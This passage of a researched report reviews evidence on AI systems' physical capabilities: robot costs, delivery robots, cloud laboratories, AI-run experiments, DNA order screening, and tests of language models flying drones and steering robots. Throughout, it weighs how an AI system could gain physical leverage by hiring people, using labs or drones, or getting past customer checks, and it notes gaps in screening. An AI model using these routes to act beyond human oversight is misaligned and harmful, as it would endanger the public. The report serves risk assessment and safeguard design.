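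Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded about 52% of the time across these challenges, that turning the key took about five times as long as it takes a person, and that nobody showed the robot opening an unfamiliar lock. A 52% success rate means an average of about two attempts per success, which may be good enough where failure does no harm but is less acceptable where a failed attempt could break the key in the lock. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a worse result from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks.

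Understanding AI's *why humanoid robots wont catch up* quotes Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, who thinks solving manipulation would unlock more than 90% of the value in robotics. That may well be true of commercial value, but a camera over somebody's house could give the camera's owner a good deal of leverage even though it has little commercial value.

### What robots can do more cheaply than people

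*What work can robots do?* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, finds that robots can already do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. The paper defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes driverless cars as well as robotic arms and humanoids.

The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, describes the method. The researchers went through about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and weighted them by the time workers spend on them and the number of people employed. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of that, so

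0.46 × 0.74 ≈ 34% of all working time

The 74% includes tasks that robots can do only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line, and these make up most of the total. The researchers distinguished them from tasks that robots can do in a fairly orderly place, such as a warehouse, or an unpredictable one, such as a public road.

The 74% doesn't contradict the Epoch review, which gives low ratings to most tasks involving objects, because the two used different tests. Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could cope with a kitchen or a lock it had never seen, while Anthropic asked whether a robot could do the task in at least one setting. A robot that packs identical boxes on a production line passes Anthropic's test easily, but only because people have already arranged the boxes, the line and the lighting.

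The researchers compared the cost of using a robot for the task with the cost of a worker. Robots compare well in packing, because they can do 97% of the work in that occupation, but badly in welding. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the welder.

Anthropic expects it to take 40 years for the cost-competitive share to reach 10% if robot prices fall as they have in the past. 최 gives that rate as about 3% a year, which makes it possible to work out how much cheaper robots would have to be:

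0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

Prices would have to fall by about 70%; another 20% off the price would bring the share to only 0.8% of working time. A 70% drop would take about 40 years if prices fell by 3% a year, about 12 years at 10%, and five or six years at 20%. The 40-year forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast prices fall. Small drones show that prices can fall much faster than 3% a year when an industry grows quickly, though a robot that climbs ladders has many more parts than a quadcopter.

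Robots' capabilities have historically improved slowly, too. Anthropic finds that each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work they still can't do. The trend covers decades in which engineers programmed most robots by hand, so I wouldn't put much weight on it now that robots can learn from demonstrations.

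The 74% figure gives some support to the claim about cheap hardware, and the 0.3% figure matters less than it seems to. Employers buy robots only if they save money, but an AI system, or a person directing one, might pay five times what a worker would cost to watch a building or frighten someone. The index also covers only jobs that employers legally pay people to do, so it leaves out most of the uses that worry people.

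But the cost figures do support the argument that an AI system would start by hiring people, since people are cheaper than robots for all but 0.3% of tasks. The evidence on repair work also supports it. Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs robots can do little of even in highly controlled settings, which fits Lee's argument that the cost of fixing robots will keep people employed.

### Starship's slow spread

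Starship Technologies is a good test of how quickly cheap machines spread once they work. Two founders of Skype set it up in 2014 to build sidewalk delivery robots, knee-high boxes on six wheels that carry about 10 kg at walking pace. A restaurant worker puts the food in, and the robot drives to the customer, who unlocks the lid with a phone. By October 2025 the company reported 9 million deliveries and a fleet of about 2,700 robots.

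Starship's robots have made more deliveries than the four drone companies combined, enough to show that the robots work, but their total is still tiny compared with the market. DoorDash, which relies mainly on human couriers, handled about 2.6 billion orders in 2024 alone, nearly 290 times as many as Starship had delivered in its history.

The robots seem to have spare capacity. Even if a third of the 9 million deliveries were made in the latest year, each robot would have made only about three a day (3 million ÷ 2,700 ÷ 365). A 3-kilometre round trip takes half an hour at walking pace, so a robot could in principle make 20 in a ten-hour day. But people tend to want lunch at the same time, so a company that sizes its fleet for the busiest hour will have many robots idle for the rest of the day.

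The slow spread has several plausible causes. San Francisco restricted sidewalk robots in 2017 and Toronto banned them in 2021. Human couriers are fast, can climb stairs and supply their own bicycles. The robots need decent pavements, and Rivière and Denain note that robots of this type occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Each new location also needs a map, a deal with local restaurants and somebody to look after the robots.

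Starship's record doesn't show which of these problems matters most, because the company has avoided most of them at once. Much of its business is on university campuses, where one landlord can give permission, the paths are good and thousands of customers live close together. Its success there is therefore weak evidence of how well its robots would work in an ordinary city.

Delivery robots can work well without being common. They had already made millions of deliveries when there were still few on the street, and the ones that worked well in 2018 had not led to a robot on every street by 2026. Their limited spread matters more than their reliability to an AI system looking for machines to use, since it could only take over or hire robots where somebody had already found a reason to put them.

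In October 2025 Starship said it wanted more than 12,000 robots by 2027. If it reaches that number and each robot stays as busy as before, a shortage of robots and permissions was probably limiting its growth. If the robots sit idle, the more likely explanation is that most customers were satisfied with bicycle couriers.

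## Automated laboratories and AI-run experiments

Laboratories are the main place where machines already make things without humanlike hands and where AI models have begun to choose what those machines make. Coefficient Giving had a laboratory in mind when it conceded that robots far short of an autonomous army could be catastrophic.

But laboratory machines are too expensive to be expendable. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions basic pipetting robots that cost $16,000 and says that contracts with one commercial laboratory reportedly start above $250,000 a year. The evidence therefore supports the claim that specialised hardware, rather than expendable hardware, is enough. An AI system can make some things without good robotic hands if it can use machines that people have installed, stocked and kept running.

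### How a cloud laboratory runs an order

In a cloud laboratory, machines run experiments that customers specify remotely in software. Some researchers call it a "self-driving laboratory" if AI also analyses the results and plans the next experiment, though there is no agreed distinction between the terms.

Suppose a detergent company wants a cloud lab to test which of 90 mixtures keeps a stain-removing enzyme working longest. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how such an order would work. The company first creates a profile with a name, an affiliation and payment details. It then specifies the mixtures and measurements in the laboratory's software, which translates them into instructions for the machines. The company sends a sample of its enzyme, or the laboratory uses its own stock.

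A liquid handler, essentially a row of pipettes on a moving frame, puts the ingredients into small wells in a plastic plate. An incubator keeps the plate warm, and a plate reader shines light on each well to measure how active the enzyme still is. The company can often watch the data arrive and adjust the experiment. At the end it gets a report and sometimes a physical product.

Automated labs don't need robotic hands because all plates have the same outer dimensions, so a simple gripper can carry any of them to any machine. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one such system at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each instrument sits on its own cart, with a robot arm that lifts plates in and out and a track that carries them to the next cart. One dispenser uses pulses of sound instead of pipettes to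 eject droplets from one plate to another.

People still prepare the chemicals, stock the machines and remove used plates. They also fix faults, sometimes from home, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. They can restart a stalled program remotely, but someone has to be in the room to pick up a dropped plate. Brockmann and colleagues add that cloud laboratories have no good substitute for a person who watches an experiment and catches mistakes early, and that some techniques still lack automated equipment.

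Much of the human work comes before the first run. Each laboratory has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff help customers adapt a procedure to the machines and test it. For *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people, including operators of automated laboratories, and found that setting up a new procedure still takes a lot of human effort and unwritten know-how.

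This makes automation worthwhile only for experiments that customers repeat many times. If setting up takes F hours, and each experiment then takes h hours of labour by hand or a hours with machines, automation starts to save labour after

n = F/(h − a)

experiments. With invented figures of 400 hours to set up, one hour by hand and six minutes with machines, the break-even point is about 440 experiments. Running 30,000 experiments would take 3,400 hours of labour instead of 30,000. Running just one would take 400 hours instead of one.

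That may be why there are so few cloud laboratories. RAND researchers counted 15 organisations in five countries in 2025. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, most of these run private platforms that outsiders can't use, there are only a handful of commercial services, and getting started with one is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account. Millions of drones are for sale to anybody with a credit card, but an AI system that wanted to use a cloud laboratory would have to get past the sales staff and engineers at one of a few companies.

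### Coscientist and A-Lab

In December 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in *Nature* one of the first experiments in which a language model ran laboratory equipment. Their system, Coscientist, combined GPT-4 with web search, a tool for running code and the manuals for the machines. They asked it in plain English to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon-based molecules. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose from the chemicals available, calculated the amounts and wrote the code for a liquid handler. When a command to a heating unit failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the code.

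The liquid handler did the mixing and heating, and measurements confirmed that both reactions had worked. People supplied the chemicals and moved plates between machines, but made no decisions during the run. Chemists had used both reactions for decades, so the experiment tested the AI's control of the equipment rather than its ability to discover new chemistry. Another early system, *GPT-Lab* (2023), also went from a request to a measured result, but GPT's answers were wrong often enough that the developers had to add automatic checks and retries.

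Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers chose targets that computer models predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and proposed alternatives when a recipe failed. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and carried the products to an X-ray machine, and other software identified what the products contained.

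Only 37% of the 355 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target, or about one success per 2.7 attempts. A failed attempt wasted some powder and furnace time but didn't affect the next one, so the lab could make up for its low success rate by running more attempts, much as a firm can make up for unreliable drones by buying many cheap ones.

In 2024, the chemists Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's data in *PRX Energy* and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was often poor. The predictions also assumed that the atoms of different elements would sit in an orderly pattern, but the critics thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which some of those atoms are mixed at random. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said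 the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are useful in this dispute: whether the machines ran the intended experiment, whether the result informed the next one, and whether the record supports the final claim. A-Lab did fairly well on the first two and badly on the third. Xu and colleagues warn that a laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence.

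A drone operator can usually see whether a parcel arrived, but an AI system that makes a material has to rely on measurements to know what it has made. If it misreads them, it may carry on with the wrong product, and running more experiments won't help if every analysis contains the same mistake.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's protein experiments

The best-documented recent case is a project OpenAI announced in February 2026, in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free synthesis makes a protein in a mixture that contains the working contents of broken-up bacteria, instead of inside living cells. The project used a harmless protein that glows green, so a plate reader could measure the yield from its brightness. GPT-5's task was to find the mixture that made the protein most cheaply.

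| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the ingredients and amounts | GPT-5 |
| Checking that each plan was possible | Software, using rules that people wrote |
| Writing the machines' procedures | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing the cell extract, DNA and other stocks | Ginkgo staff, with an outside supplier for the DNA |
| Loading and unloading the machines | Ginkgo staff |
| Dispensing, moving plates, incubating and measuring | Machines |
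| Interpreting results and planning the next round | GPT-5, with some human guidance |
| Retesting the best mixtures in small tubes | Ginkgo staff, by hand |

Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing nearly 30,000 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

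Both records come from small tubes, so the comparison between them is fair, but the tubes let in more oxygen than the plates that the machines mostly used. GPT-5's cheapest mixture made about 3 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.3 in the plates, so a gram made there would have cost about ten times as much. People made the protein that beat the record, using the mixture that GPT-5 and the machines had found.

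It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the staff improved the cell extract and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, and any of these changes could have contributed. Smith, Wong and colleagues don't report a comparison in which a person or ordinary optimisation software chose the mixtures for the same machines. However, GPT-5 had proposed several of the earlier paper's key ingredients before it saw the paper, which is some evidence that it contributed chemical knowledge.

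Few serious mistakes by GPT-5 reached the machines. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. The rate was low partly because software checked the designs first. The team expected some designs to fail these checks, so they had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

The control interface also made GPT-5's job much easier. GPT-5 essentially filled in a form listing the contents of each well and didn't have to direct a robot arm, much as a drone can be given a destination while its flight controller handles the flying. But this meant that GPT-5 could do only the kind of experiment that Ginkgo's staff had already set up.

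GPT-5 sometimes identified a problem that only people could fix. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty says the "really wild moment" was seeing a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. Some early entries reported that results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. The staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%.

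Smith, Wong and colleagues write that chemicals and plastic plates, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. That suggests each experiment took little labour once everything worked. The result may not transfer easily to other products, though. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

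### Other experiments from 2025 and 2026

In several other strong results, AI did much of the thinking and people did the laboratory work. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system, Robin, had identified an existing eye drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the hypothesis and the experiments and analysed the data, while scientists carried out the tests. In December 2025 OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient, though people again did most of the laboratory work.

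*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes an immunology case in which a team gave GPT-5 Pro its data on immune cells. The model offered explanations that the researchers had missed despite their expertise, and proposed follow-up experiments that held up in the laboratory. It also correctly predicted that a brief chemical treatment would make certain engineered immune cells better at killing cancer cells.

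A few projects automate more of the work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) presents AutoDNA, a laboratory that can make, copy and read DNA. Its AI models plan experiments, respond to the state of the instruments and use the results to improve the next design. It can serve several users at once, which is harder than repeating one experiment, but it works only with DNA and related molecules.

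These results fit the argument that an AI system would start by having people do its physical work. Scientists already carry out experiments that AI models suggest, because they want the results. However, they are trained and can spot a bad suggestion before wasting a month on it.

### A trial with 153 novices

People without that training may get much less from an AI model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use the leading AI models. The core tasks required skills that have both medical and dangerous uses: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used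 in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

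Less demanding measures suggest that AI helped a little. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical model that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

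Automation would remove only part of the difficulty. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, though the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on practised technique. Assembling DNA was much harder. The AI models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials for it, and a liquid handler would have used them without correcting the errors.

A novice using a cloud laboratory would also have to turn a rough plan into a procedure that the machines could run, which at present largely means relying on the laboratory's staff. Automation therefore moves much of the skilled work from people at the bench to automation engineers, at least until AI models can write and debug the procedures. OpenAI and Ginkgo chose not to have GPT-5 do this, so their project doesn't show whether it could.

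The AI models in the trial are also old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biology software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. Better models would probably do most to prevent the errors in sequences and materials, since those came from a lack of knowledge. Hong and colleagues say their results don't estimate the worst case for frontier models, or the effect of combining a model with tools that automate laboratory work.

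### Customer checks and order screening

Laboratory suppliers often ask who the customer is and what the order is for, a safeguard that drone sellers mostly lack. The practice is most developed among companies that make DNA to order. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) traces it to an industry group's rules in 2009 and US government guidance in 2010.

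*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* divides the screening of DNA orders into checks on the sequence and checks on the customer. The company compares the ordered DNA with potentially dangerous sequences and verifies that the buyer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for it. When in doubt, some companies contact the customer's local biosafety authority. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, by the developers of the free screening system SecureDNA, proposes automating this step. A biosafety officer would give a researcher a digital certificate covering approved materials, and the researcher would submit it with the order.

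Companies don't apply these checks consistently. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. When the report came out, the United States had no universal screening requirement, but it required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, also finds that uptake varies between countries, often because governments have not yet considered the issue. Most orders are harmless, and DNA is only one of many things a dangerous project would need, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of dangerous orders would succeed.

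Cloud laboratories have less experience with screening. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, describes proposals for customer checks and a security consortium like the one for DNA companies. Smith, Hanke and colleagues would base a laboratory's safeguards on what an intruder with full control could make there, not on what the laboratory normally handles. Laboratories that can't work with living things or DNA would need no extra safeguards. The most capable ones would need thorough identity checks, review of the requested experiments, strong cybersecurity, staff vetting and outside audits.

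Reviewing experiments is likely to be harder than screening DNA, because the same technique can serve a medical project or a harmful one. But there may be fewer harmful experiments to catch at present. Smith, Hanke and colleagues judge that commercial automated laboratories probably have very limited ability to make harmful biological agents, though nobody has formally tested this. Most of their interviewees thought making them would take extensive work by people on site.

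Customer checks should work better against an AI system acting alone than against a person who uses AI, because the person may have a university job and a plausible reason for the order. In either case, Smith, Hanke and colleagues think the laboratory's staff would probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. That could become less likely as laboratories handle more orders with fewer people.

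## Tests of general-purpose AI models controlling drones and robots

Since 2025, researchers have tested how well general-purpose AI models, the kind people use for writing and coding, can control machines that move around. GPT-5 could take any amount of time over each of Ginkgo's plates because a laboratory machine waits for its next instruction, but a walking robot may fall over before a model produces one.

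### Two ways to run a machine

An AI model can command a machine step by step. It receives a picture from the machine's camera, replies with a command such as "turn left 30 degrees", and gets a new picture once the machine has moved. Alternatively, the model can write a program that then runs the machine without further help. The program might check the camera many times a second and correct the course each time.

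A model that gives commands step by step can respond to unexpected situations, such as a closed door, but each command takes seconds. A program that the model writes in advance reacts almost instantly but can handle only the situations it was written for.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for how quickly models can issue commands. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes a command about every 12 milliseconds. Models that answer without reasoning first take 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a lot of reasoning, a command typically takes 15 to 60 seconds. Even if response times halved every year, models that answer without reasoning first would need eight or nine years to become fast enough.

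How much this matters depends on the machine and its task. An arm bolted to a table can stop and wait, and a quadcopter can hover while its flight controller keeps it level. But hovering doesn't help if the drone is supposed to follow someone who keeps walking.

### How much the control interface matters

Berman and colleagues compared 12 models on several robots, mostly in simulation. Their study comes from the Frontier Red Team, a group at Anthropic that measures potentially dangerous abilities. When a model controlled a legged robot's joints, the researchers paused the simulation until it replied, so those results show what the models could do if their response time didn't matter.

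| Machine | What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | The joints | No model ever stood it up from the floor |
| Robot dog | The joints, through a program the model wrote | The best programs balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability |
| Robotic arm | The movements of the gripper | Models completed 0% to 5.5% of tasks |
| Robotic arm | The same, with a tool that measures the distance to a chosen point | Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks |
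| Robot dog | Speed and direction, while a pretrained controller moved the legs | Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |

A pretrained controller is a separate neural network already trained to turn simple commands into coordinated movement. One is available for most commercial robot dogs. The researchers also paired the models with a pretrained controller for the arm, which proposed movements that the model could accept, change or replace. With it, every model did far better at tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

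But that improvement came mostly from the controller. On the standard tasks, it did better alone than with any of the models supervising it, because the models sometimes overrode good movements. The researchers then tried three new tasks that the controller could not do at all alone. Several models helped a little, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them.

The robot dog test shows the model's contribution more clearly, because a separate controller moves the legs but the model has to decide where to go. The models could manage simple journeys, such as finding a table marked with an X. They did badly when they had to remember a layout or plan a long route in advance, and their main problem was losing track of the robot's position. Telling them which way the robot was facing helped every model, but most extra pictures, such as depth maps, made little difference.

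The researchers saw similar mistakes on a real robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the target table and sent the robot charging at the glass until somebody stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin as safely out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. No model completed a single lap of the office corridors using only the camera.

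Models that write programs for robotic arms also depend on ready-made functions supplied by people. *CaP-Bench* tests this kind of programming on more than 100 object-handling tasks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that none of the 12 leading models tested could match the reliability of human-written programs in one attempt. When researchers took away the ready-made functions, even the best models failed, although more attempts and more computing closed much of the gap. However, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents are good enough for object-handling tasks that mainly require planning.

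Nearly every drone has a flight controller, which does much the same job as the robot dog's pretrained controller. Models should therefore be able to steer drones long before they can control a humanoid's joints. They should also make the same kinds of mistakes they made with the dog, such as losing track of where the machine is. Tests on off-the-shelf hardware mostly support both predictions.

### Project Fetch and the beach ball

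Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether AI could help people use an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. The teams first steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect a computer to the dog's sensors, write a program to steer it, and make it find and fetch the ball without human control.

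The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the dog. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice they found online and gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint.

The people on the team using Claude still made mistakes. They told their robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the dog and switched it off before it hit anyone.

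Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, couldn't do the tasks alone, and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

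| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Two teams on one day are a small sample, and an experienced roboticist would have been much faster than either. But Opus 4.7 was nearly 19 times as fast as the better team, so a different group of beginners probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Much of the teams' delay came from reading documentation and working out which of several methods would connect to the robot dog. AI models are good at this, so unfamiliar hardware is no longer much of an obstacle for them once a person has plugged it in.

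Opus 4.7 still failed to bring back the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough. People with handheld controllers had managed it after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously. The hardware was therefore good enough and the problem was the software, which fits Cotra's view that control is a bigger limit than bodies. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably succeed with more time and better supporting tools.

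### Drone-Bench and the wall

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* moved on to flying. In 2026 the AI company and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, looked at whether models could make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. A search-and-rescue team could use this ability, and so could a stalker. Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, with five subtasks:

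- Reconstruct: make a map of the office from video.
- Localize: work out where the drone is on the map.
- Navigate: get the drone from one room to another.
- Detect: recognise the right person in the drone's pictures.
- Follow: keep that person in view as they move.

The models wrote software for each subtask, and Andon Labs tested it in simulation. Andon Labs had also tried having the models control the drone step by step, but this made the drone too slow to follow anyone, and the models were bad at it.

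Staff at Andon Labs, who know AI well but aren't full-time roboticists, set the baseline by using coding agents to write their own software for all five subtasks. Together, their programs completed the whole task on a real drone. A model that matches the baseline has therefore done about as well as a small team of competent people with modern tools, though a specialist might do much better.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every subtask, and Fable 5 did best overall. Over ten simulated runs, its average score matched the baseline on three of the five subtasks, and it matched the baseline at least once on a fourth. It never did so on the fifth, making the map, where the best score of any model was about 47% of the baseline.

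A model that matches the baseline in only 10% of independent runs has a 65% chance of matching it at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9^10), so the average result is a better guide to what would happen on a single flight. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that the models' average results lag about six months behind their best ones.

Fable 5 then flew the real drone. It detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline software did, but it couldn't get from one room to another. It once flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The navigation problems started with errors in the map, which made it harder to work out where the drone was and therefore to choose where to fly.

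Sending more drones wouldn't solve this, because ten drones with the same faulty map would all hit the same wall. The operator would have to make a new map for each attempt, or at least notice what went wrong on the previous attempt.

The companies expect the whole task to become feasible suddenly once models can make good maps. That is plausible, but errors can still add up. If each of five subtasks worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, the drone would complete the whole task only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

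Anthropic sells some of the models compared, so its interpretation should be read with caution. But Andon Labs ran the tests and has not given Anthropic access to Drone-Bench, so Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on the test itself.

### Why scores on drone tests disagree

Other researchers have measured how well models steer drones step by step. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents DroneCATS, in which the model sees one picture at a time and can fly towards a point in it, turn, stop to think, or declare that it has arrived. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MissionBench, which has longer tasks such as reading a car's number plate, taking a closer look at a burning ship or dropping a package beside a tent.

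| Test | What the model does | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-Bench | Writes software for each part of the job | Matching software that people wrote with AI | Four of five subtasks in at least one run |
| DroneCATS, simulated | Gives step-by-step commands | Getting close to a target and declaring arrival | 64% of flights |
| DroneCATS, real drone | Gives step-by-step commands | The same, within 1.5 metres | 55% of flights |
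| MissionBench, simulated | Gives step-by-step commands | Completing a whole mission | 35% of missions |

The tests in the table measure different things, so models can appear nearly ready to fly drones on some tests and still fail two times out of three on others.

Several models took both DroneCATS and MissionBench. Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized Chinese model, succeeded on 39% of simulated flights in DroneCATS but only 10% of missions in MissionBench. A smaller version with 9 billion parameters scored 21% and 3%. Because the same models scored far lower on MissionBench, much of the difference in headline scores comes from the difficulty of the tests rather than the ability of the models.

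MissionBench has stricter requirements. In an inspection, for example, the drone must finish within 5 metres and 15 degrees of the position that a human pilot chose. Some models stopped far too early or circled landmarks until they ran out of steps. Others arrived but gave the wrong answer, such as reporting a rhino as an elephant.

The interface makes MissionBench harder for people too. People flying with a keyboard completed 84% of missions, but those restricted to the same pictures and commands as the models completed 70%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 35%. The interface therefore accounts for about 30% of the gap between a person at a keyboard and the best model, though only five people took part.

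DroneCATS partly measures whether a model follows instructions. Park and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 9B flew close enough to the target in 63% of runs but succeeded in only 21%, mainly because it often failed to declare that it had arrived. The success rate therefore understates how well the model could reach the target, although not declaring arrival is still a failure if the drone has to stop at the right place.

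Models look better at programming in a separate set of tests by an aerospace engineer. The tests have four control problems, such as estimating a drone's position from patchy sensor readings and designing a controller that moves it from one point to another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved each of the four at least some of the time, and the overall success rate of Claude models rose from about 20% to 60% within three months. But the models could submit 15 to 30 attempts at each problem, and the problems have well-known textbook solutions, which are much less help with Andon Labs' mapping task.

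The results also differ because some tests penalise delay and others don't. MissionBench limits the number of commands instead of the time, so a slow model loses nothing by thinking. DroneCATS runs against the clock, and some of its targets move. The distance that a target covers while the drone waits for its next command is

distance = speed × delay

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves nearly 5 metres during a 3.5-second delay. Park and colleagues flew a small DJI Tello drone with five models, including one with only 2 billion parameters that they had trained on examples of drone commands. Each model flew the drone ten times to still targets, such as an egg or an umbrella, and ten times to moving ones, such as a toy plane.

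| Model | Delay per command | How far a walking person gets | Success with still targets | Success with moving targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on drone commands | 0.6 seconds | 0.8 metres | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 seconds | 4.1 metres | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 seconds | 4.9 metres | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The small model came first overall, but its lead of 11 successes to Gemini's nine could easily be chance. The contrast between still and moving targets is more convincing. Gemini was nearly perfect with still targets but never succeeded with moving ones, even though they moved at only 15 centimetres a second. In simulation, without the extra delay from the radio and video links, Gemini had reached moving targets about half the time.

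A small, fast model can also run on a computer that a drone can carry, so it wouldn't need a connection to a data centre. But the training that made this model a better pilot did not improve its planning. When it had to direct four drones that other models were flying, it succeeded only 3% of the time.

Directing several drones at once also causes delays. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 50% of the tasks when it flew four simulated drones itself, and 93% when it gave only general orders and a separate, faster model flew each drone. Models flying all four drones themselves took about seven seconds to choose each set of moves, so the group moved only about eight times a minute instead of 29.

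Some weaker models also made the same mistake with every drone. Qwen 3.5 27B gave all four drones identical instructions in 75% of its movement commands, although each had a different view.

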